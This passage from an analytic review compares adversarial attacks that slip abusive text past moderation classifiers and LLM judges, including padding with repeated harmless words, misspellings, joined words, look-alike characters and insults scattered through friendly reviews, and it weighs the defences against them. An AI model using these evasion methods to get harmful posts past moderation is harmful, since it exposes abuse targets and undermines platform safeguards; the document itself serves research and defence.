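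An attacker with a few attempts may need a different kind of attack from one with a hundred. Chen and colleagues' 2023 follow-up compared random typos with typos in the words that a model's scores marked as most important. It again used at least 100 variants of each text, this time film reviews. RoBERTa's accuracy on the unaltered reviews was 95.3%.

| Characters changed | Average accuracy, random words | Average accuracy, important words | Every variant correct, random words | Every variant correct, important words |
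|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.1% | 71.7% | 35.5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 54.6% | 2.1% | 29.7% |

A single variant is much more likely to fool RoBERTa if the typos are in important words. With a hundred variants to try, however, random typos fool it on more reviews than typos in important words do. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an attack having fewer combinations to explore when it is restricted to certain words. Seeing only pass or reject is therefore a serious handicap for someone who can risk only one or two posts, but a smaller one for someone who can keep trying. Few platforms would tolerate a hundred attempts at the same message, and the test used film reviews rather than insults.

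### Edit distance, grammar and fluency

Chen and colleagues also measured their secondary goals. The table gives the average changes for successful attacks on HSOL.

| Attack | Edit distance | Added grammar errors | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.8 | 0.03 | +89% |
| PWWS | 18.1 | 0.06 | +249% |
| BERT-Attack | 22.1 | 0.06 | +313% |
| SememePSO | 13.4 | 0.06 | +217% |
| DeepWordBug (5) | 9.1 | −0.01 | +257% |
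| DeepWordBug (25) | 19.0 | −0.09 | +132% |
| ROCKET | 1,083.4 | 44.99 | −98% |

ROCKET scores by far the worst on edit distance and grammar, but by far the best on perplexity. Chen and colleagues accept the poor edit distance and grammar as a reasonable trade-off for success, validity and fewer queries. The repeated words alone could explain the perplexity result.

If a language model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

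perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a 14-word tweet has a perplexity of 100. An attacker adds 180 copies of "peace", and the model, having noticed the pattern, gives each copy a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text is then

(100¹⁴ × (1/0.9)¹⁸⁰)^(1/194) ≈ 1.5.

Perplexity falls by 98%, the same as the reported figure, even though the original 14 words are unchanged. The starting perplexity and the 0.9 are assumptions, but starting at 50 or 500 still gives a fall of at least 97%.

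The other datasets fit this explanation. Perplexity fell by 96% on Jigsaw2018, where ROCKET also added 180 copies of "peace". When ROCKET added 20 copies of "any", perplexity fell by 46% on EDENCE and rose by 34% on FAS. When it added only 11 copies of "up", perplexity rose by 166% on CGFake and 181% on Amazon-LB. If ROCKET made texts more fluent, its misspellings should have lowered perplexity on these two review datasets as well.

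The grammar measure can also be misleading. DeepWordBug's heavier setting appears to improve the grammar of tweets slightly while making them much harder to understand, perhaps because the checker can't detect errors in a sentence when the altered words aren't in its vocabulary.

Neither measure is a good substitute for human judgement. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues found that neither perplexity, grammar errors nor sentence similarity consistently predicted which altered texts people would consider valid. The amount of editing predicted this better, but they defined it differently for each kind of attack, so it can't be used to compare ROCKET's padding with a synonym attack.

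### Was the test fair to search-based attacks?

The older attacks' largest handicap was losing the scores they were designed to use. TextFooler averaged a success rate of 9.5% on Advbench, but 80% or more in Li and colleagues' tests with scores. The datasets differ, so scores may not account for the whole gap. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a setting closer to moderation. Against Perspective, which returns scores, TextFooler succeeded on 92% of hateful texts and changed about 11% of the words. PWWS succeeded on 82% and DeepWordBug on 79%. These results were within 12 percentage points of those *HateBench* reported on other texts from the same collection.

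Testing attacks without scores is realistic for platforms that show only verdicts, but a competent attacker who couldn't see scores would not use TextFooler unchanged. They could, for example, run the attack on a private substitute model and submit only the result. *Q-FAKER* tested this by running attacks on a BERT classifier until they succeeded, then submitting the altered texts to a convolutional network, an older and simpler type of classifier.

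| Attack | HSOL: transferred | HSOL: direct, verdicts only | SpamAssassin: transferred | SpamAssassin: direct, verdicts only | FAS: transferred | FAS: direct, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 37.0% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 0.2% | 6.8% | 17.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 49.4% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 2.2% | 33.8% | 92.4% |

The direct results come from Chen and colleagues, who attacked BERT, so the table can't isolate the effect of the method. Still, TextFooler succeeded more than three times as often on HSOL by transfer, with one submission to the victim, as by direct attack, with an average of 78 queries. On spam, transferred BERT-Attack texts succeeded 17.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for ROCKET. On FAS, however, direct attack was much better.

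Another alternative is an attack designed to work from pass-or-reject decisions alone. Maheshwary and colleagues had already published one, which Chen and colleagues included in their survey of earlier work but didn't test. TextHoaxer, another attack of this kind, appeared in 2022. LeapAttack (2023) and HQA-Attack (2024) came too late for the experiment.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe a recent attack of this type that is meant to work with few queries. Like Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, it starts from random synonyms that change the verdict and then improves the text. To learn which words matter without scores, it counts how often a change at each position appears among the changes that fooled the classifier. If f(j) is the count for position j, the importance of that position is

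exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t)),

where the sum covers every position t in the text. Suppose the counts for "That idiot should stop posting." are 3 for "idiot", 1 for "stop" and 0 for the other words. "Idiot" then has an importance of 78%, "stop" 11% and each of the others 4%. The attack uses these figures, together with estimates of similarity and fluency, to decide which new versions are worth a query.

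Guo and colleagues report that LBA outperforms earlier decision-only attacks on six language models. Such an attack might not have beaten ROCKET on success, because it can't start unless random synonyms change the verdict. Its main advantage would probably have been validity, where the synonym attacks in Chen and colleagues' test did worst on toxic text. But Guo and colleagues aim for changes that people won't notice, so LBA uses some of its queries on a goal that an abuser may not have.

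ROCKET also benefited from being tuned for each task. Chen and colleagues mention no such tuning for the older attacks, and they don't say which texts or classifiers they used to tune ROCKET. If these overlapped with the final test, ROCKET's success rates are somewhat too high. They also didn't add padding to the older attacks, although an attacker could add 180 copies of "peace" to a tweet before running DeepWordBug. Without testing the older attacks with padding, we can't tell whether ROCKET did better because simple rules are better than searching or because padding is better than substitution.

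Testing the attacks only on BERT may have favoured BERT-Attack, which gets its substitute words from a copy of the same model. It may also have favoured ROCKET, if 180 repeated words cause more errors in BERT than they would in another model.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Chen and colleagues' experiments are fairly easy to repeat. Their research group at Tsinghua University, THUNLP, released the code and data as *Advbench* (2022), which includes the processed datasets and separate scripts for training the classifiers, running the older attacks and running ROCKET. The group last changed the code in February 2023.

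*Q-FAKER* comes closest to a replication. Its newly trained BERT classifiers were within about three percentage points of the original accuracies on all eight datasets, which suggests that the data and the victim classifier are reproducible. But it ran the older attacks with limits of 20 queries or fewer, so its success rates can't confirm the much higher ones in the original experiment. It also left out ROCKET, which was designed to need few queries and would have been the most informative comparison under those limits.

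## Do defences stop rule-based attacks?

Defences can undo much of the damage from a simple edit if the defender knows which edit to expect. Chen and colleagues tried only one defence on ROCKET, and it was designed for a different kind of attack.

### A detector for unusually rare words

Chen and colleagues used a detector from Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. It exploits the tendency of synonym attacks to replace common words with rarer ones, and works in three steps:

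1. Find the words that are rare in the classifier's training data.
2. Replace each one with the most common word of similar meaning, using WordNet and word vectors.
3. Classify the new version, and flag the original text as an attack if the classifier has become much less confident in its first verdict.

In symbols, the detector flags a text X if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where X′ is the version with commoner words, y is the classifier's verdict on X, f gives the probability of that verdict, and γ is a threshold that the defender chooses.

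In an example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in praise for a romantic comedy, and RoBERTa labelled the result negative. After the detector restored the original words, RoBERTa labelled the text positive with 99.9% confidence.

The method could also work on "That dunce should stop posting." Replacing "dunce" with "idiot" would raise the toy classifier's score from 0.22 back to 0.60. But the method can do little with "That id iot should stop posting. peace peace peace", because no thesaurus lists "idiot" as a synonym for "id" or "iot", and "peace" is too common to replace.

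Chen and colleagues gave the detector only texts that had already fooled BERT. The table shows the percentage of these texts for which it restored the correct label.

| Attack | HSOL | Jigsaw2018 | Amazon-LB | CGFake | EDENCE | FAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85 | 23 | 58 | 4 | 43 | 57 |
| PWWS | 88 | 68 | 49 | 5 | 47 | 62 |
| SememePSO | 80 | 51 | 53 | 9 | 60 | 71 |
| BERT-Attack | 17 | 15 | 18 | <1 | 25 | 28 |
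| DeepWordBug (5) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepWordBug (25) | 1 | <1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | <1 |
| ROCKET | 13 | 7 | 14 | <1 | 8 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best existing defence can't handle their simple attack. This detector does fail against it, but Mozes and colleagues had already stated that the detector covers only word-level attacks. DeepWordBug evaded it even more often than ROCKET did on every dataset except CGFake, where the detector restored almost nothing. The detector's performance depends on whether an attack breaks words or replaces them. BERT-Attack is a partial exception, probably because many of its substitutes aren't synonyms of the original words, so looking up synonyms doesn't recover the originals.

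The detector still changes the ranking of the attacks. SememePSO fooled BERT on 67% of HSOL tweets. If the detector restored 80% of those, SememePSO's success rate would fall to about 14%. By the same calculation, ROCKET's would fall only from 72% to 63%.

The detector's main drawback is false alarms. Mozes and colleagues tuned it to flag at most 10% of unaltered reviews, and in their tests it flagged 9.3% of long film reviews and 11.4% of short ones. On a forum where attacks are rare, most of the posts it flagged would be unaltered. A platform could instead classify the version with more common words, without flagging anything. That would do less damage, since RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 0.2 percentage points for long ones and 1.8 for short ones.

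### Seven models, six attacks

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues had tested defences against simple edits four years earlier, in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven hate speech models from published research. Two were character-based and trained on Wikipedia comments. The other five were word-based and trained on tweets, some from the dataset that Advbench calls HSOL.

They altered the hateful test texts in six ways:

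- swapping two letters inside a word
- replacing letters with digits that look similar
- removing all spaces
- inserting a space into each content word
- adding 10 to 50 common English words
- adding 10 to 50 words typical of the harmless training texts.

As a defence, they retrained each model on a training set doubled in size with altered copies of its texts. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall R (the share of hateful texts that the model flags):

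F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the table, the first number in each pair is the F1 score under attack and the second is the score after retraining. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that misses every hateful text scores 0. CNN+GRU and LSTM are types of neural network, and the numbers after some names distinguish training sets.

| Model | No attack | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces removed | Spaces inserted | Common words added | Harmless words added |
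|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, regression | 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Character-based, neural | 0.75 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.67 |
| Word-based, CNN+GRU 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.27 |
| Word-based, CNN+GRU 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.74 |
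| Word-based, CNN+GRU 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.63 | 0.18 → 0.70 | 0.14 → 0.64 |
| Word-based, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.15 → 0.69 |
| Word-based, regression | 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.30 |

The character-based models never failed completely, because they use sequences of one to five characters, and some of these survive an edit. "Idiot" contains the pairs "id", "di", "io" and "ot", and "id iot" still contains three of them. "Idoit" keeps only "id", which helps explain why swapped letters hurt these models and inserted spaces did not. A word-based model treats both versions as unknown words.

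Retraining worked best against replacing letters with digits, because the same letter always became the same digit and the models could learn the new spellings. It also worked fairly well against inserted spaces. A space can split "idiot" in only four places, so a model can learn the pieces.

Retraining works less well against joined words. To a word-based model, "Thatidiotshouldstopposting" is one unknown word. Retraining adds that exact string to the model's vocabulary, which helps only if someone posts the same message again. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵ five-word messages, far too many to learn one by one.

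Gröndahl and colleagues also tried two forms of cleaning. A spelling corrector raised the scores on swapped letters to between 0.36 and 0.68. For six models, these scores were within 0.05 of those from retraining, but the third CNN+GRU did much worse, scoring 0.43 with the corrector and 0.61 with retraining. For the character-based models, they removed every space from the training and test texts, so that adding or removing spaces had no effect. These models then scored between 0.72 and 0.74 under both spacing attacks, close to their original 0.75.

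Added words hurt both kinds of model. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in treating hate speech detection as classification. One hateful sentence makes a post hateful however much harmless text surrounds it, but a classifier decides by which kind of text is more prevalent. Retraining helped six of the seven models against added words and made the seventh worse. That model's harmless class consisted mostly of offensive tweets, so adding ordinary words had barely affected it before retraining.

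These results make retraining look more effective than it is, because each model was tested on the same kind of edit it had just been trained on. They may also overstate the danger of joined words to newer models. None of the seven models used subword tokenization, which would split the joined message into pieces, some of which might have appeared in the training data. An attacker could also combine edits. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added the word "love", the five word-based models scored 0.01 or less, while the two character-based models scored 0.52 and 0.55.

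### How Perspective changed after its first attacks

Google's Perspective service is a rare chance to see a deployed classifier before and after an attack became public. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine sample phrases from the service's demonstration website on February 24, 2017, shortly after Perspective launched. They misspelled insults or broke them up with dots and spaces. An edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of altered insults and use it without testing each new phrase.

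In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same phrases and edits, then tried their own attack, which joined the words together and added "love". The averages below are over the nine phrases.

| Text | Year of test | Average toxicity score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrases | 2017 | 0.85 | 0.79–0.91 |
| With the 2017 edits | 2017 | 0.14 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Original phrases | 2018 | 0.94 | 0.88–0.99 |
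| With the 2017 edits | 2018 | 0.72 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Joined words and "love" | 2018 | 0.34 | 0.15–0.37 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all nine edited phrases would have passed in 2017 and only one in 2018. Gröndahl and colleagues infer that Google had updated the service, though they don't know how. With the new combination, all nine scored below 0.40, the limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

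Eight of those nine scores were 0.35 or 0.37, although the phrases were quite different. Hosseini and colleagues found in 2017 that Perspective gave a score of about 0.34 to most random or misspelled words. The combination may therefore have worked mainly by making the text unreadable to the model, with "love" adding little. A forum with a threshold of 0.3 would have caught eight of the nine, but might also have rejected many harmless messages with unfamiliar words.

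Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, also report that the 2017 edits no longer worked. They posted the work in 2025, but it cites web pages last accessed in 2019 and seems to be a class project from about that time, so it is poor evidence about Perspective today. They altered hateful tweets and counted a success when a tweet no longer scored above 0.66 on Perspective. Swapping letters in the two most toxic words succeeded for 31% of the tweets, and removing spaces succeeded for 80%. A tweet that fell to 0.6 would count as a success, though many forums would still reject it. Their best result, 86.8%, also includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score, which a platform could hold for a moderator. Without those tweets, the result is 79.8%.

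Jigsaw later built a model that needs no fixed vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*). The researchers tested it on English comments in which each letter had up to a 50% chance of being replaced with a readable substitute, such as "4" for "a". It did better than the existing Perspective service and two models with fixed vocabularies at every level of alteration, but all of them got worse as the changes increased.

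They then trained the new model further on comments altered at the 30% level. Its AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, returned to its original 86.0%. A model with a fixed vocabulary recovered only to 84.5%, 2.1 points below its starting level. The new model went live on December 9, 2021, but only for ten languages that Perspective had not supported before. English stayed on the older system then, although Jigsaw planned to move the other languages to the new model over time.

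*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) states that Perspective had not significantly improved since Hosseini and colleagues' test. This claim is mainly about negation, so it does not necessarily contradict the 2018 results. Perspective could have improved at handling misspellings without improving at negation. In 2017, adding "not" to the nine phrases lowered their scores only to between 0.65 and 0.84, even when the result was no longer an insult. Later tests with search-based attacks also suggest that Perspective's updates blocked particular tricks but not others, since TextFooler still succeeded on 92% of hateful texts in 2026.

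Perspective will close at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Researchers will no longer be able to rerun the 2017 phrases. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that used the service as a measuring tool.

### Cleaning up the text

The easiest defence is to undo known tricks before the text reaches the classifier. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Its ordinary normalization rules convert variants such as full-width letters to a standard form but don't change the Cyrillic "a", so a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes. Kahu and Ahuja propose such a table, along with deleting invisible spaces and splitting joined text into dictionary words, but they didn't test any of these methods.

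These steps can damage ordinary writing. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble Russian. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian, so a filter can't safely delete them all.

Experts disagree about how much spelling correctors help. Goyal and colleagues write that a spell-checker can easily detect character-level attacks. Gröndahl and colleagues' results suggest this is too optimistic, although their program was designed to produce typos that a corrector would miss. In Le and colleagues' test, cleaning the text barely reduced the success of the combined attack on RoBERTa. Many human respellings are apparently too far from the dictionary form, or too close to another word, for a corrector to fix.

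Hosseini and colleagues warn that spelling correction may also cause more false alarms, but they don't measure this effect. The risk is probably greatest for dialect and slang, where a corrector may turn a harmless word into an offensive one. Mozes and colleagues' false alarm rates come from film reviews, so they can't be used to test this. The rise in false alarms on TaeBench+ is still the clearest warning about retraining on altered text, but everyday typos may not have the same effect as the deliberate alterations in TaeBench+.

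### Rewriting the text first

A language model can attempt a more general repair. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a model called ATINTER to turn altered texts back into the originals before classification. They ran TextFooler on the training data and kept each intermediate version as well as the final one, so that the model also learned to reverse partial attacks. They also paired unaltered texts with themselves to teach it to leave ordinary writing alone.

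The table shows attack success rates against BERT. The attacks had access to the defended system's scores and had no query limit. This makes the test harder for the defences than Chen and colleagues' test, in which the attacks finished before the detector ran.

| Attack | Short film reviews, no defence | Short film reviews, ATINTER | News, no defence | News, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95% | 76% | 82% | 27% |
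| PWWS | 87% | 77% | 57% | 36% |
| TextBugger | 69% | 60% | 52% | 36% |
| DeepWordBug | 81% | 75% | 61% | 50% |
| BAE | 66% | 66% | 15% | 13% |

ATINTER helped most against TextFooler, the attack it was trained on, and less against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings were not in its training data. It lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most 0.5 percentage points on each of four datasets. Training it on ROCKET's edits would be an obvious next step.

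ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains only the last layer of the classifier. Larger rewriters worked better but would take even longer. Gupta and colleagues didn't test ATINTER on toxic text, and they urge anyone who wants to use it for moderation to do so first.

### Scoring passages separately

None of these repairs stops padding, because the added words are correctly spelled and often common. A filter can score each passage of a message separately and act on the highest score. In the toy classifier, "That idiot should stop posting." scores 0.60 on its own, and 180 copies of "peace" in a separate passage can't lower that score. Perspective already offered a score for each sentence, according to Kahu and Ahuja.

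More passages mean more chances of a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a harmless post of 20 passages with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A stricter threshold for each passage would reduce this, but would also let more insults through. Passages can also be too short to judge. When Kahu and Ahuja tricked Perspective into scoring every word as a sentence, the highest-scoring word often didn't seem to be the most toxic. An attacker could respond by spreading the padding through the insult, though that would make the message harder to read.

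Sample Shielding, a related defence, classifies several random samples of a text and combines the results. Gupta and colleagues found that it cut TextFooler's success rate on news articles from 82% to 47%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered articles from 94.9% to 90.8%. On short film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 76.8%, probably because a sample can easily leave out the word that matters. The defence would work poorly against ROCKET, because most samples of a tweet heavily padded with "peace" would contain mostly that word.

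### Limiting repeated attempts

Hosseini and colleagues suggest temporarily blocking users whose posts fail several times. This should hinder search-based attacks most. On HSOL, ROCKET averaged 19 queries and BERT-Attack 139, so a limit of 30 attempts would stop BERT-Attack on most tweets but still let ROCKET finish on many of them.

The limit has to cover failed attempts as well as query speed. Perspective first allowed Kahu and Ahuja ten queries per second and later raised the limit to 50 on request. At ten queries per second, an average ROCKET attack on a tweet takes about two seconds and an average BERT-Attack takes about 14 seconds.

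A limit on failed attempts can punish innocent people, because someone whose harmless post is rejected will naturally reword it and try again. It also does little to stop an attacker who has a second account, a substitute model or a dictionary of edits that already work.

### Are fixed rules easier to stop?

Defenders can retrain a classifier against a fixed rule because the rule doesn't change in response. Retraining restored most of the performance that Gröndahl and colleagues' models lost when digits replaced letters, and all of the performance that Jigsaw's byte-based model lost to readable substitutes. Lowd and Meek's spam filter also recovered after retraining from attacks that added "good words", which are typical of legitimate email.

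Search-based attacks can adapt to the retrained model. When Gupta and colleagues retrained BERT on adversarial samples, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews fell only from 95% to 94%, and DeepWordBug's rose from 81% to 90%. The model's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. BeamAttack fooled the hardened RoBERTa almost every time, but it needed thousands of queries per text.

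An attack can also target the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) adds words that make detectors report an attack while the classifier still gives the correct label. The aim is to send moderators so many false alarms that they stop trusting the detector. The attack lowered the accuracy of Mozes and colleagues' detector by about 62 percentage points on average. A simple check of the classifier's confidence recovered much of the lost accuracy, reaching 80% at best. RedHerring needs scores from both the classifier and the detector, so an ordinary user couldn't run it directly.

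However, the detector in Chen and colleagues' test did far better against three of the search-based attacks than against ROCKET. Synonym searches leave rare words that a detector can look for, whereas a deliberate typo can look exactly like an accidental one. Query limits also hinder search-based attacks more than rule-based ones. Attackers can also change their rules, and Hosseini and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. In 2018, joining words and adding "love" was enough to get past a service that had learned to handle most of the 2017 edits.

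A known rule is therefore easier to stop than a search that can keep querying the defended system, but a defence against one rule may do little against another. No one has yet compared rule-based and search attacks fairly by retraining a classifier on ROCKET's edits, adding passage scoring and a limit on failed attempts, and then letting both try again.

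## Does the comparison hold when large language models do the moderating?

Chen and colleagues attacked only BERT. Since then, large language models, which are far bigger and can follow written instructions, have taken over some moderation. Misspellings seem to do less damage to these models, but other simple edits still get harmful text past them. The evidence on whether the 2022 comparison still holds is indirect, because researchers have tested these models against newer simple edits rather than against ROCKET itself.

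### How a language model moderates a post

A platform can give a general-purpose language model the text of a post and a written policy, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Alternatively, a developer can fine-tune a language model solely for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard models, for example, label text "safe" or "unsafe" according to a fixed list of hazards.

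Either kind could plausibly handle "That id iot should stop posting." better than BERT does. Large language models have learned from far more text, including a lot of careless typing, and they make better use of context, which here leaves few likely words other than "idiot". A judge can also write out the intended message before giving a verdict, whereas a BERT classifier scores the fragments directly. These explanations are guesses, since the experiments compare success rates and don't isolate the cause.

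### An insult scattered through a friendly review

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, from June 2026, describes an attack on thirteen moderation systems that hides a harmful sentence inside a five-star review. The attack spreads its words through the praise and uses position, spacing and emphasis to lead a reader's eye from one to the next. A text moderation system normally processes a sequence of tokens, not the appearance of the page, so it gets praise mixed with abuse and no sign of which words belong together.

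The attacker has a list of layouts, ranked by how easily people recognize the message in them. If the system rejects the first version, the attacker tries the next, up to a limit of three. Like ROCKET, this rule-based attack relies on harmless text and requires work that is easy to overlook, since ranking the layouts took a study of 370 people.

In the first round of that study, 120 people compared pairs of passages containing the same harmful message in different layouts, and chose the one where the message was easier to recognize. The researchers used the answers to cut 108 layouts to 21. In the second round, 250 people each read 21 texts on a phone, said whether they had found anything harmful, and typed out what it was. The researchers checked these answers by hand, because some people who claimed to have recognized the message had only copied words from the review. After this check,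 72% to 92% of participants had recognized the message, depending on the layout. The researchers kept the ten layouts that reached at least 80%.

These participants were more alert than ordinary readers because they knew the study concerned harmful language. Every text in the second round contained some, so they could also have learned where to look. But they were probably not just answering "yes" by default, since 247 people who saw only harmless texts in two further surveys reported harmful content about 3% of the time.

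The main result is that, within three submissions, the attack keeps human recognition above 86% and detection below 1%. The 86% is the recognition rate for the least recognizable layout involved, not for the particular texts that got through. The researchers also tested four older classifiers built on BERT and its relatives. These still caught 12% to 16% of the texts after three attempts, so they did better against this attack than the newer systems.

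### How much better is it than the older attacks?

In the same study, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler evaded the thirteen systems at rates from 5% to 63%, far below the layout attack's rates. These rates count every harmful text that a system fails to detect, including those it would have missed without an attack.

The table adds an estimate of those ordinary misses for seven of the systems. The study breaks down its results for unaltered texts and for a single layout attempt by category of harm. The first and last columns combine these results, weighted by the category sizes that the percentages imply.

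| System | Missed with no edits | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler | Layout attack, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 46% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 100% |
| Perspective | 28% | 32% | 33% | 33% | 98% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 23% | 33% | 33% | 34% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 23% | 22% | 23% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 98% |
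| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 91% |

Most of the apparent evasion by the older attacks is ordinary moderation error. DeepWordBug seems to add about three percentage points to GPT-4o's miss rate, and ShieldGemma missed more of the unaltered texts than of the attacked ones. The comparison is rough, because the older attacks ran on 249 texts while the other two columns seem to cover 400 entries. But the three attacks also have nearly the same rate on each system, which would be odd if their very different edits caused many of the misses.

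The older attacks may also have run under poor conditions. TextFooler's evasion rate on Perspective is only 33% here, compared with a 92% success rate in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, where it had access to scores. The researchers who measured the 33% rate don't report what feedback the older attacks received or how many queries they made. They also label the TextFooler results "Homoglyph", which suggests that the attack replaced letters with look-alikes rather than words with synonyms.

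Also, no one rated the texts from the older attacks. The recognition study covers only the layouts, so it can't show that the layouts preserve the message better than DeepWordBug's typos do.

A larger problem is that only the layout attack used a friendly review. Mixing the harmful words into a review alone evaded Perspective about 70% of the time, and adding visual emphasis raised this to 99%. So the harmless text accounts for more of the effect than the emphasis does, and the older attacks might have done much better inside the same reviews. Chen and colleagues' comparison has the same flaw, since only ROCKET used padding.

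It is also unclear why emphasis would help against a service that doesn't normally receive formatting. The formatting may have added characters to the submitted text, or the two versions may have placed the words differently.

The language models in this test are no longer new. They include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the Gemini models are small, fast versions from the 2.0 and 2.5 generations.

### Disguised characters in Chinese

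In *SinoGlyphBench* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The benchmark uses Chinese characters that look right to a reader but consist of the wrong symbols. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so a writer can type the two parts separately and readers will still recognize the whole. A second kind of edit replaces parts of a character with look-alikes from other scripts, such as Japanese.

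People can usually recognize individual characters altered this way. Two annotators looked at 572 altered forms without context and identified the original character 99% of the time. Reading a whole sentence of altered characters may be harder.

The benchmark's main innovation is to separate the effect of altering the words that determine a text's correct label from the effect of altering the rest. Annotators marked these key words, such as an insult or the group it targets, in each of 980 texts. In "That idiot should stop posting.", they would mark "idiot". The researchers then made three versions of each text, with only the key words altered, only the other words altered, and both altered, and compared each with the original on the same model with the same instructions. In a stricter set of 157 texts, the key words and the other words contain equal numbers of alterable characters, so a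 difference between their effects can't simply reflect the amount of editing.

Over 176,916 such comparisons on twelve models, the share of harmful texts missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts wrongly labelled harmful rose by 4.7 points. The models chose among four labels, two harmful and two not. The table shows how often they chose the right one.

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Originally correct labels that stayed correct |
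|---|---|---|
| Key words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Other words | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Altering the key words does about twice as much damage as altering the rest. Altering both does more damage than the sum of the two separate effects, which is 6.5 points. This fits the idea that language models use context to recover an altered word, which is harder when the context is altered too.

Results differ very widely between models, which the average does not show. The next table uses the stricter set, with both parts altered and the input given as text.

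| Model | Correct labels kept, characters split into parts | Correct labels kept, look-alikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

Wang and colleagues also located each model's first error by asking it to transcribe the text, write out the intended message and then give a label. At their main setting, the first error was in the transcription for 25% of altered texts, in the intended message for 12%, and in the label for 33%. These shares depend on how close a transcription has to be to count as correct. Many of the wrong labels probably had nothing to do with the disguise, because the models often disagreed with the benchmark on unaltered texts too. They gave the expected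 label to only 51% of texts marked "hostile" and 30% of those marked "abusive". The human annotators had also often disagreed with each other before settling on final labels.

Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped only slightly. With text input, it raised the share of correct labels kept from 84% to 85% for split characters and from 76% to 78% for look-alikes. On average, giving the models a picture of the text improved results for look-alikes but worsened them for split characters. That comparison covers only ten of the twelve models because the other two couldn't process images.

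### Judges under obfuscation and padding

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compares even newer models. They are five LLM judges (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models), two purpose-built classifiers, and Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities, not text, for questions the developer has set in advance.

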